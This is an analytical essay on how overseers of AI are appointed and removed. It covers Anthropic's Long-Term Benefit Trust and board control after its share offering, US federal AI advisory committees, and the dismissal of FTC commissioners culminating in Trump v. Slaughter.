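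Investors lost influence in the offering. Before it, common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and investors holding preferred stock from private funding rounds elected Razavi. The founders now decide all three seats, so Razavi needs their support to stay on the board. The trust kept its four seats and now faces fewer possible opponents, though those that remain are better organised.

Class F lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their joint company for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Until then the board is undivided, so every director presumably comes up for election each year.

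A buyer of most of the Class A shares would then need two annual meetings to win a majority, as on any board divided into three classes. But while the trust elects four directors, such a buyer can win at most three seats. The staggered terms would therefore matter most if the trust also lost its special share.

### The seat that employees can decide

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, one of the trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. When the trust nominates that director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the company's employees.

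The condition affects only one seat. The trust can choose three directors freely and the founders can choose three, so the designated director would have the deciding vote in a dispute between them. The employees might determine who that director is.

The founders and employees together can overrule the trust on the designated seat, but the founders cannot use the procedure to stop the trust from replacing its other three directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is therefore too broad in concluding that the two groups can overrule the trust. The founders also cannot count on winning the vote, because they hold no Class E stock, the class created for employees. Staff who distrusted the company's leaders could side with the trustees, which would weaken any complaint from the founders that the trust had acted alone.

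Still, employees are not neutral, because their managers report to executives whom a hostile board might replace, and many own shares whose price could fall in a public fight. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees could also be voting on a director they barely know. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that anyone who leaves for a competitor loses the special voting stock, so critics who had left for a rival would have no say.

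Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice of director. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board.

The trust has more influence over the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, are both trust appointees. Hastings is the lead independent director. The trustees could ask these directors whether management was taking risks seriously without first having to win a vote.

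### Who can change the trust

For more than three years, the public had to rely on Anthropic's summaries of the trust agreement. On 22 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed them four days later. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus.

This addresses much of the complaint about secrecy, but only after the trust had chosen most of its trustees and elected a majority of the board. Loops had also asked Anthropic to publish a Voting Agreement. The trust appeared to be a party to that agreement, which could conceivably have determined whom the trust appointed. Rijo's inventory includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a Voting Agreement.

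In 2023, Anthropic described three ways to change the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the company's board or with the other stockholders. Under the third, which Anthropic called a "failsafe", sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power over the board, but Anthropic gave no percentages in that explanation. Since the trust now has the right to elect a majority of the board, the highest threshold should apply.

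*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gives the failsafe, which lets a supermajority of stockholders rewrite the trustees' powers, as the main reason to doubt the Trust's power. A trustee who knows about the failsafe may avoid provoking stockholders, even if they never try to use it. Whether that fear is realistic depends on how large the supermajority is and who can assemble it.

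The share offering may have changed the answer. If the failsafe counts votes the same way as general shareholder matters, the founders start with 50.1 per cent and nobody can reach a supermajority without them. With their support, a two-thirds threshold would require about a third of the Class A votes, a three-quarters threshold half, and an 85 per cent threshold about 70 per cent. The founders also each own roughly 240 million Class A shares, and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, so they would need somewhat fewer votes from other holders than these figures suggest.

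Counting by ownership would give far more weight to large investors, including business partners whose shares normally carry no vote. The founders' Class A shares come to about a tenth of the company, judging from the figures in Lichtenberg's report.

Under either method of counting, an ordinary majority of investors cannot overrule the trustees. Under the first method, however, the founders can protect the trust from everyone else and are also the group best placed to overrule it. This is uncomfortable for the trustees, because their job includes choosing directors who supervise two of those founders.

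Loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation in force before the offering that let stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The failsafe that lets stockholders override the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement. Someone who read only the certificate would have thought the trust much more secure than it was.

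Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone other than the trust acquires the Class T stock, or that the stock ceases to exist. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would be much weaker without the trust, which was meant to give most directors a reason to take the public benefit seriously by making them answer to people who hold no shares.

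Stockholders can also pressure the trustees through the courts. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The paper does not list members of the public, whose interests the trust exists to protect, among those who can enforce it.

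Some of those investors also do business with Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that several suppliers bought shares at the time of the offering, including Google (about $10 billion) and Broadcom (about $1 billion). Broadcom supplies computing equipment and has offered to help finance it. Suppliers like these profit when Anthropic builds and sells more. If the trustees pushed for slower development, a supplier might have reason to object and, depending on the size and age of its stake, standing to sue.

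### The argument over one-year terms

The trust's designers chose one-year terms so that trustees would be "frequently reevaluated by their peers". A one-year term also limits the damage a poorly chosen trustee can do. Neither investors nor executives vote on reappointment.

Critics such as Yoshino and Lemos reply that a trustee who must win re-election every year is never secure. To serve nine years, a trustee would have to be re-elected eight times, while an Oversight Board member would need only two nearly automatic renewals.

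Because trustees decide whether to renew each other's terms, the risk is a change in the majority. If three of five trustees became reluctant to oppose the company, they could decline to re-elect the other two and be the only trustees left within a year, unless the agreement requires more than a majority. If terms were staggered and lasted three years, removing both dissenters could take up to three years.

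The same speed would help if the three were right and the other two had lost sight of the trust's purpose. Short terms strengthen whichever group has the majority. They help correct a mistaken appointment, but they do little against a mistake most trustees share, because no outsider votes on the trustees.

Anthropic also has a role in choosing new trustees, because the existing trustees select them in consultation with the company. Anthropic can't veto a candidate through this consultation, and it might alert the trustees to a conflict of interest they would otherwise miss. But the company can express a preference every time a seat opens, and seats have opened often. It also chose the founding trustees, including Shah, who has served throughout and has probably taken part in every later selection. A clearer rule would limit Anthropic to reporting conflicts of interest and failed background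 checks.

Trustees have turned over often, but mostly for reasons other than their colleagues' votes, so the trust's record provides little evidence that annual review works as its designers hoped. Bahl and Robinson each served more than two years, and Shah has served about three, so their colleagues must have re-elected them or let them stay on after their terms expired. Cuéllar left within a year, so he is unlikely to have left because he failed to win a second term, unless his first was shorter than usual. Matheny and Christiano gave other reasons for leaving.

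Anthropic's 2023 explanation does not mention a holdover rule for trustees. If trustees leave automatically when their terms expire, failing to hold elections for a year could leave the trust with no trustees and nobody entitled to choose new ones. A court can usually appoint a trustee in that case, but the company might make an important decision in the meantime without the trust's oversight. Anthropic's directors would stay in office after their terms expired under Delaware's default rule.

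The ban on financial interests is the best of the protections. Trustees hold no Anthropic shares, so they lose no money if they help delay a profitable model. This matters a great deal at a company that reached a value of more than a trillion dollars, where most investors and many employees would have a fortune at stake in the same decision.

The ban on trustees holding a financial stake in Anthropic does not remove every conflict. Matheny owned no stake and left because of RAND's policy work. The ban also doesn't cover the directors whom the trustees elect, and the directors make the decisions. Anthropic noted in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with those of stockholders. A director with Anthropic stock might find it harder to vote against a release than the trustee who appointed her would.

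Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The four trustees serving in late October had distinguished careers in health, national security, economics and physics, but none was known mainly for work on AI safety, the first kind of expertise that Anthropic lists for the trust. Bernanke's experience of financial crises may be useful when a company has to act before it is certain of a danger, but it will not help him much in judging whether a test of a model's behaviour was any good. The trustees could fill their empty fifth seat with a specialist in AI safety.

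### If the trustees opposed management

As Anthropic went public, Stokel-Walker asked who could say no if its commercial interests conflicted with its mission. The trust's visible work consists mostly of appointments, which provide little evidence of how it would act in such a conflict. Anthropic welcomed the new directors, but even forceful private objections by the trust would have left little trace in the public record.

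The trustees have one regular public outlet, a two-page commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. They can use it to criticise the company, but the company publishes the report, and a yearly commentary is too slow for a dispute about next week's release. DeepMind's health reviewers had a stronger arrangement because they published their own reports.

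To dismiss the chief executive, the trustees would first have to fill their empty board seat, because their three directors cannot outvote the other three. If the vacancy was the designated seat, the nominating committee could send the trustees' nominee to an employee vote. All four of the trust's directors would then have to vote for the dismissal if the three whom the founders elect opposed it. The trustees could replace a director who refused, but that would take time and warn management of the planned dismissal.

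Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share offering to put more pressure on this structure. A sudden clash with the chief executive would move the share price within minutes, and the trustees would hear from investors, suppliers and staff at once. Public shareholders could not vote out the trust's directors, but they could sell their shares.

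The founders could resign in protest and take much of the staff with them. If at least five founders also gave up their places in the founders' company, Class F would disappear after 90 days. The trust would then have more formal power over Anthropic than ever, but it would also have to find new people to run the company.

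## US federal advisory committees on AI

In April 2024 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI joined a new board that advised the US Department of Homeland Security on AI. The department dismissed the members less than nine months later and then abolished the board. Another outside group, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), advises the president. Congress required it by statute and it still exists, but the public can no longer easily find out who its members are.

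### How federal advisers are appointed and dismissed

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies. The detailed rules, which the government reissued in December 2025, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025).

A committee cannot meet until its agency has filed a charter setting out the committee's purpose, size and cost. Most committees end after two years unless the president or the agency head renews them. Four at the Department of Commerce ended on 30 September 2025 because nobody had renewed them, according to the department's *Federal Advisory Committees*.

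An agency head can also end a "discretionary" committee early, meaning one that the agency chose to create or that Congress allowed but did not require. The agency head cannot do this to a committee required by statute or presidential directive.

Agencies must give each committee a "fairly balanced" membership. They are supposed to consider whom its recommendations might affect and to look widely for candidates. The rules set no maximum share for any one group, so the agency largely decides what counts as balanced.

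Members can serve in different capacities under the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that supports NAIAC. Someone appointed for her own expertise is a "special government employee", who must obey conflict-of-interest laws, file a confidential financial report each year and take ethics training. Someone appointed on behalf of a particular interest is a "representative", and the charter does not impose those duties on her. The same chip-company executive could be either, depending on whether the government wants her own judgement or her industry's view.

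Unless a statute, presidential directive or other founding authority provides otherwise, members serve "at the pleasure of the appointing or inviting authority", which can remove them at will and sets the length of their terms. The rules encourage agencies to limit terms, but only to keep the membership balanced. They also direct agencies to ensure that whoever appoints the members does not inappropriately influence their advice. Even if an agency follows that instruction, its advisers will still know who can dismiss them. The rules create no right that a member could enforce in court.

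An agency that dislikes a committee can also control it more quietly, by not letting it meet. A federal officer must call or approve every meeting, and can adjourn one whenever she thinks the public interest requires it.

### Homeland Security's AI board

President Joe Biden directed the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in an October 2023 executive order on AI. Its job was to advise the secretary of homeland security on how power grids, airlines, pipelines and other critical infrastructure could use AI safely. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) sets out the membership rules.

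The secretary exempted the board from FACA because of the "sensitive nature" of its subject. The department still promised a balanced membership and appointments without regard to political affiliation, but FACA no longer required either.

The board could have up to 35 members, plus the secretary, who chaired it without a vote. Members served two-year terms and could be reappointed twice, for up to six years in all. They served at the secretary's pleasure, and the notice did not provide for staggered terms or holdover. Every member, including the academics and civil-rights lawyers, formally had to serve as a representative of an interest, and the department expressly barred members from serving as special government employees.

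The department named 22 members on 26 April 2024, in a press release that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reprinted. Sorting them by employer gives a rough measure of the industry's presence.

| Affiliation | Organisations | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and their suppliers | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 10 | 45% |
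| Other companies | Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman, Occidental Petroleum | 3 | 14% |
| Government | State of Maryland, City of Seattle, White House science office | 3 | 14% |
| Nonprofits and researchers | Brookings Institution, Center for Democracy and Technology, Humane Intelligence, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Stanford University | 6 | 27% |

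All ten people in the first row were chief executives. They needed two more votes for a majority, and the heads of the other three companies could have supplied them. It is debatable whether Adobe and Cisco belong to the AI industry, and without them the industry had eight seats, or 36 per cent. If the secretary had filled the 13 remaining seats with people from outside the AI industry, its share would have fallen from 45 to 29 per cent.

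The number of seats the ten companies held does not measure their influence, because they compete with one another, disagree about regulation, and would not necessarily have voted together. Inviting them also made some sense, since the people who build AI systems know a good deal about how they fail. But a board about infrastructure needs people who run infrastructure, and this one had nobody from an electric utility, even though Fortune reported that its tasks included protecting power-grid operators from AI-driven attacks.

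The board was to meet in early May and then every quarter, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board*. Its main public product was a framework that the department developed with the board and published in November 2024. The framework suggested responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. It was voluntary, and the board's chief executives had helped write this guidance for their own firms.

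### Nine months of a two-year term

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, acting Homeland Security secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. In a memo seen by Reuters, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* lists the AI board among the affected bodies and adds that members were welcome to reapply.

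Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on the same day, so no presidential directive required the board any longer. On 7 March the new secretary, Kristi Noem, abolished it along with seven other bodies, so members could no longer reapply. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) records the decision. The stated reason was that abolishing them was in the department's best interest.

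The board probably did not lose its members because of its advice. Huffman's memo treated it the same way as committees on boating safety and customs fees, and there is no public sign that it ever clashed with the department or a developer.

Protection from dismissal would have kept the members on the board only until about April 2026. Their terms had all started together and would have ended together, so the new administration could then have replaced the entire board, 15 months after taking office.

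### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires the secretary of commerce to set up the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) (PolicyRisk, *Title 15, §9414*). Congress exempted the committee from the two-year termination rule in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The current charter, filed on 13 September 2024, runs for four years unless the proper authority ends or renews it sooner.

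The charter allows between 9 and 35 members, whom the secretary of commerce appoints after considering recommendations from Congress, industry, universities and others. They are unpaid. Terms are generally three years, though the secretary may appoint some members for one or two years to stagger the terms. After two consecutive terms, "regardless of the length", a member must take a year off.

Under that last rule, a member with two full terms serves six years, while a member with two one-year terms has to leave after two years. The secretary decides the length of each person's terms, and can therefore cut someone's service short without ever refusing to renew it.

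NIST supports other committees with firmer rules than NAIAC's. Roughly a third of its earthquake committee's members must be new or reappointed each year, and anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the departed member's term, according to NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* (2025). NAIAC's charter contains neither requirement.

The charter also has no holdover clause. However, vacancies alone cannot stop the committee from acting while a few members remain, because a quorum is a majority of the serving members who have no conflict of interest in the matter, or half if the number of members is even. A committee of four could act with two present, although it would be well below the charter's minimum of nine.

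The charter requires the committee to report to the president and Congress at least once every three years, but for a while it published much more. An archived page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), lists recommendations on field-testing AI tools, using AI for science and public reporting of high-risk government uses, among others. A subcommittee dealt with AI in law enforcement, including facial recognition.

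On 28 January 2025, eight days after the change of president, the committee voted for a draft report with ten AI priorities for the new administration. Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) puts American competitiveness and innovation first among the report's broader themes. FedScoop reported that the members, all appointed by the previous administration, told Trump's officials that the list would help the new administration achieve its goals. Good advisers try to be useful to whoever is in office, but members who serve at a new secretary's discretion also have a reason to sound agreeable, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is at work.

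### A committee without a public list of members

NIST announced the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in April 2022. Members appointed for a full three-year term finished it in April 2025, three months into the new administration, and without a holdover clause they needed reappointment to continue. The secretary of commerce therefore may not have needed to dismiss anybody. Also in April 2025, NIST called for nominations to NAIAC and nine other committees.

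Four other members joined in September 2024, according to the Department of Commerce, and their full terms would run until September 2027. It is unclear whether they are still members. NIST last updated the committee's official page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, in July 2026. The page had no scheduled meetings and no member list, which was available only by email request. It also had no information about what had happened to the earlier members.

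Under federal rules, a committee's website should include a roster, so NIST was falling short of ordinary practice. The charter calls for at least two meetings a year. An empty calendar in July suggests that the committee was not very active, but it doesn't prove that the committee missed that minimum.

NIST was still inviting nominations and told candidates that members might be asked for advice on the administration's AI Action Plan, so the committee may resume work with new members and a different agenda. The Commerce Department still lists the committee without the "terminated" label it has put on many others.

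| | Homeland Security's AI board | NAIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Presidential order | Statute |
| Members | Up to 35, all representatives | 9 to 35, including experts under ethics rules |
| Term | Two years, up to three terms | Usually three years, two terms in a row |
| Staggering | No provision | Optional |
| Holdover | No provision | No provision |
| Removal | At will | At will |
| Position in July 2026 | Abolished | In existence, no meetings scheduled |

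### What the statute protected

The statute probably saved NAIAC from abolition. The Department of Commerce ended 14 advisory committees on 28 February 2025, but NAIAC was not among them. The department's *Notice of Termination of 14 Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) shows that it ended only committees it was free to end.

The statute guarantees that the committee will exist, but it does not protect any member's seat. The department sets members' terms in the committee's charter, which also gives the secretary discretion to remove them.

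Homeland Security offers a larger sample. In January 2025 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), sent Noem a list of 35 of the department's advisory committees and marked 20 of them as created by Congress. Huffman's memo had removed the members of all 35. When Noem abolished eight bodies in March, none of the 20 was among them. As at Commerce, a statute kept committees in existence but did not protect their members from removal.

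Longer and staggered terms did not protect members of the National Science Board either. Congress created the board in 1950, and it typically has 25 members with staggered six-year terms. If members serve out their terms, no president can replace most of them within two or three years. Besides advising, the board approves major research grants. PBS News reported that in April 2026 members received an email on Trump's behalf ending their positions "effective immediately".

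To protect advisers, Congress would have to set their terms in statute and explicitly limit their removal. The dismissals at independent regulators have shown that courts might not uphold such a limit.

### Should an elected government choose its own advisers?

There is a good democratic argument for removal at will. Voters choose a president, who is responsible for the government's decisions, and it makes little sense to require that president to take advice from people a defeated rival picked. The president probably wouldn't read the advice anyway. Peters accepted much of this in his letter of complaint, writing that "every President has the right to their own advisors".

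Administrations of both parties have used the power. Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, dismissed the members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council and appointed new ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)*. Noem renewed the council in March 2025 and gave every member a three-year term. Terms had previously ranged from one to three years.

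The argument is strongest for committees that only advise. A dismissed adviser had no legal power to lose and can still criticise the government from outside. The argument is weaker for a body that investigates, because its work depends on members staying until they finish. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacking incidents, was investigating a Chinese intrusion into telecommunications networks when the Department of Homeland Security removed its non-government members (Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025)). An AI overseer that investigated accidents could be interrupted in the same way.

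Mass dismissals can also make advice worse. A computer scientist who had worked with two Department of Homeland Security committees argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that mass dismissal was guaranteed to produce members who told the department what it wanted to hear. "Guaranteed" is too strong, and his claim that the dismissals broke with past practice overlooks Mayorkas's earlier purge of one council. But the later purge was larger, and anyone invited to join a federal committee now knows that they may lose their place after an election.

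Marvi Matos Rodriguez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the week Trump removed her from the National Science Board, she had been reviewing an 80-page report on top of her job in the energy industry. She said the point of six-year terms was to do something that would "go beyond administrations".

Peters objected mainly to the timing, because the department had dismissed people without having "well-qualified replacements ready to step in". Appointing replacements can take a long time; Trump did not name the first members of his science council until 25 March 2026, 14 months into his term, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

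Holdover could reduce the gap without giving advisers tenure. A charter could let the appointer dismiss a member at any time and for any reason, but have the dismissal take effect only when a successor accepts the seat. The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board has a similar rule for trustees when their number would otherwise fall below three. A new administration could still get the advisers it wanted, but it would have to choose them before the current ones left. An agency could still avoid advice by not calling meetings, so the rule would work only if the members could also call them.

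## US regulators with fixed terms: the Federal Trade Commission and proposed AI regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main existing US commission with power over AI developers. It can demand documents from a developer, sue one that deceives its users, and hold a company to an order for many years, but it does not license models or decide whether they are safe to release. Unlike federal advisers, who have never had much legal protection from dismissal, FTC commissioners were protected for decades by a 1914 law, until the Supreme Court struck down that protection in June 2026.

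### Five seats and seven-year terms

The president nominates the FTC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). A commissioner who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the departed member's term. A commissioner whose term has expired stays until a successor takes office, with no time limit. Commissioners may not have another job, and the president chooses the chair from among them.

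The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 let the president dismiss a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". For 90 years, courts treated these as the only grounds for dismissal, so a president who disagreed with a commissioner had to wait for her term to end.

With five evenly staggered seven-year terms, a president who started with no allies on the commission would need about 2.8 to 4.2 years to appoint a majority. In practice it usually takes much less time. No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party, so a new president normally inherits two from his own party and needs only one more.

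In 2025, Donald Trump was on course for a 3–2 Republican majority on the Federal Trade Commission within three months of taking office, without dismissing anybody. Lina Khan, the Democratic chair, had been serving under the holdover rule since her term expired in September 2024, and she left soon after he took office. Two Democrats and two Republicans remained. Trump made one of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, chair and nominated a third Republican, Mark Meador, whom the Senate confirmed in April.

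The party limit caps each party at three of the five seats but doesn't require the president to fill the other two. A commission with two Republicans and three vacancies complies with the law.

### Fifteen months in court

On 18 March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons for removal listed in the law. Slaughter was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Senate had confirmed her the year before for a new term ending in September 2029.

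The dismissals gave Trump a majority on the commission a few weeks sooner. Their more lasting effect was to remove two commissioners who could read the commission's confidential files, publish dissents and, in a close case, persuade a Republican colleague.

Both commissioners sued. Bedoya resigned in June 2025, saying that he could not afford to go without an income, and the court dismissed his claims as moot (Mayer Brown, 2026). The ban on other employment probably made his position worse. A dismissed commissioner may have to go unpaid until the courts decide, because taking another job would undermine her argument that she is still a commissioner.

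Slaughter continued her lawsuit and won twice. A district judge ordered her reinstatement in July 2025, and in September an appeals court refused to suspend the order. The appeals court reasoned that the government had no likelihood of success because the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection from removal for the same commission in 1935. But she was back at work for only a few days in total before the Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had let the dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, stand while her case continued.

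More than fifteen months passed between Slaughter's dismissal and the final ruling. Even if she had won, she would have missed nearly all of that time on the commission, along with every vote it took. A legal limit on removal protects members much less if courts let a dismissal stand while they decide whether it was lawful.

The Congressional Research Service reports dozens of similar dismissals at independent commissions since January 2025 and lawsuits by members of at least eight agencies. Few dismissed officials can pay for a year or more of litigation, so a president who dismisses many at once can expect some to give up.

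### The end of Humphrey's Executor

*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) also concerned an FTC commissioner. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey in 1933 over policy differences. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court unanimously decided that Congress could limit removals at the FTC because the commission's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" (making rules and deciding cases) rather than executive. Congress relied on the decision when it designed dozens of later commissions.

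The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president, and that officials who exercise part of that power do so on the president's behalf. The president answers to voters for what those officials do, he reasoned, and can control them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also relied on history, especially a debate of 1789 in which, on his reading, the first Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of departments.

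The argument applies to the FTC only if its work is executive. The majority held that making rules, deciding cases and suing companies are all plainly executive. It described an agency as exercising executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", which would cover almost any AI regulator with real powers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that the delegates who wrote it never debated the subject. In her account, early judges and politicians held a wider range of views on removal than the majority admitted, and Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also asked why only the agency that influences monetary policy should keep its protection from removal.

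That agency is the Federal Reserve, whose governors' protection the Court upheld on the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Trump had said he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor, for cause, but the Court found that the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Protection against removal without cause, where it survives, therefore includes a right to answer the accusation. Sotomayor's question is a good one, but it offers little help to a new AI regulator, which would have no historical tradition to cite.

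Very little of *Humphrey's Executor* is left. Roberts wrote that if anything more remained of it, the Court was overruling that too. The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect from dismissal judges on specialised courts inside the executive branch, such as the Tax Court, or "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department. It also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", in a passage quoted by Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The points about inferior officers and agencies that assist Congress matter for the AI bills now before Congress.

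### What terms and holdover are worth now

The FTC's terms still last seven years and expire on different dates, but the staggering now restrains only a president who chooses to respect it. It may still have some effect, since dismissing a commissioner attracts attention that an ordinary expiry doesn't.

The president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission alone but needs the Senate to confirm new ones. In March 2025, the president removed two members, which immediately changed the commission's partisan split from 2–2 to 2–0.

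The effect of the holdover rule has changed more. Commissioners in the middle of their terms are now as vulnerable to removal as those whose terms have expired, so the rule no longer makes anyone less independent, though it still keeps seats filled.

But when the president can remove commissioners at will, holdover also lets him bypass the Senate. He can keep a commissioner he likes in office for years after her term expires, without another Senate vote, by not nominating a successor. If she then opposes him, he can dismiss her immediately. Congress wrote the holdover clause to prevent vacancies, on the assumption that presidents could not dismiss commissioners freely. Limiting holdover to, say, one year would restore the Senate's vote while still allowing time to find a successor.

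### The commission that kept working and the board that couldn't

A president who dismisses members without replacing them may also disable the body, depending on its quorum rule. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how US counterterrorism programmes affect privacy, has no authority over AI developers, but it is a useful comparison with the FTC because it has the same size and party limit.

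| | Federal Trade Commission | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Five | Five |
| Term | Seven years | Six years |
| Most seats for one party | Three | Three |
| Grounds for removal in the statute | Inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance | None listed |
| Quorum | A majority of the commissioners in office and able to take part | Three members |
| Dismissed in early 2025 | Two of four | Three of four |
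| Left afterwards | Two | One |
| Still had a quorum | Yes | No |

Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democrats on 27 January 2025. One seat was already empty, so a single Republican remained, two short of a quorum. Staff could continue some existing work, but the board could not adopt a report or open a new investigation in its own name. Two of the dismissed members sued and won before a district judge, but an appeals court later sided with the government. The board had also lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018, because members left and nobody replaced them.

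The FTC never had this problem because, under its statute, a vacancy does not affect the powers of the remaining commissioners, and its rules count the quorum from those in office. Two commissioners were therefore enough for a quorum in March 2025. Meador's arrival made three, and the two who remained after Melissa Holyoak left in November to become a federal prosecutor in Utah were still a quorum.

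Swapping the quorum rules of the FTC and the privacy board would have created problems at both. The FTC would have been unable to act for about a month in spring 2025 and again from November, and the privacy board's one remaining member could have issued reports in the name of a five-member bipartisan board.

Whether a fixed quorum is worth the risk of a shutdown depends on what happens when the overseer does not act. The privacy board oversees the government, so an administration that does not want oversight benefits when the board lacks a quorum. If an AI regulator had to approve every model before release, losing its quorum would stop all releases, and developers would press the president to fill the seats. If the regulator instead had to act to block a release, losing its quorum would let every model through. A fixed quorum is therefore much safer under a licensing law than under a law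 that only allows the government to intervene.

### Rytr and the chatbot inquiry

The commission took two notable decisions on AI after the dismissals, and they point in different directions.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The three commissioners then in office, all Republicans, voted for the inquiry. Slaughter and Bedoya would probably not have opposed it, and their two votes could not have blocked it, so their dismissals did not change the result. A commission that had set out to shield large developers would be unlikely to start this way, although the orders only required information.

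Rytr is a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024 the commission accused it of offering a tool that could generate detailed customer reviews with little connection to what the user typed. The vote was 3–2, with Ferguson and Holyoak against. Khan's term had expired by the time the commission made its order final in December, but the holdover rule let her stay. Without her, the commission would have been split between two Democrats who had supported the complaint and two Republicans who had opposed it.

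A year later, in December 2025, Ferguson and Meador reopened the case and cancelled the order. They cited the AI Action Plan, in which the administration had told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation.

The dismissals probably mattered this time. Holyoak's seat was empty, so if Slaughter and Bedoya had still been commissioners and had held to their earlier view, the vote would have been 2–2 and the order would have stood, at least until the Senate confirmed a fifth commissioner.

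A change of policy explains this better than capture does, even though the commission withdrew a restriction on an AI company after the president had removed the people who supported it. Ferguson had published his objections in 2024, when he was in the minority and Joe Biden was president. He argued that the commission was condemning a tool because somebody might misuse it, without showing that anybody had. He may have been wrong, since a tool that invents customer reviews has few honest uses, but he held the view before it was convenient. The action plan was also public and applied to the whole industry, and Rytr was not a powerful company with obvious means of buying favours.

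Capture would look more like a commission that dropped a case against one developer while pursuing its rivals for the same conduct, or that justified its decisions with views its members had never held before. Commissioners could also serve a president's friends instead of the president's policies. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes these harder to tell apart because it requires commissioners to answer to the president, and a commissioner who closes a case on instructions may be carrying out a legitimate policy or doing a favour.

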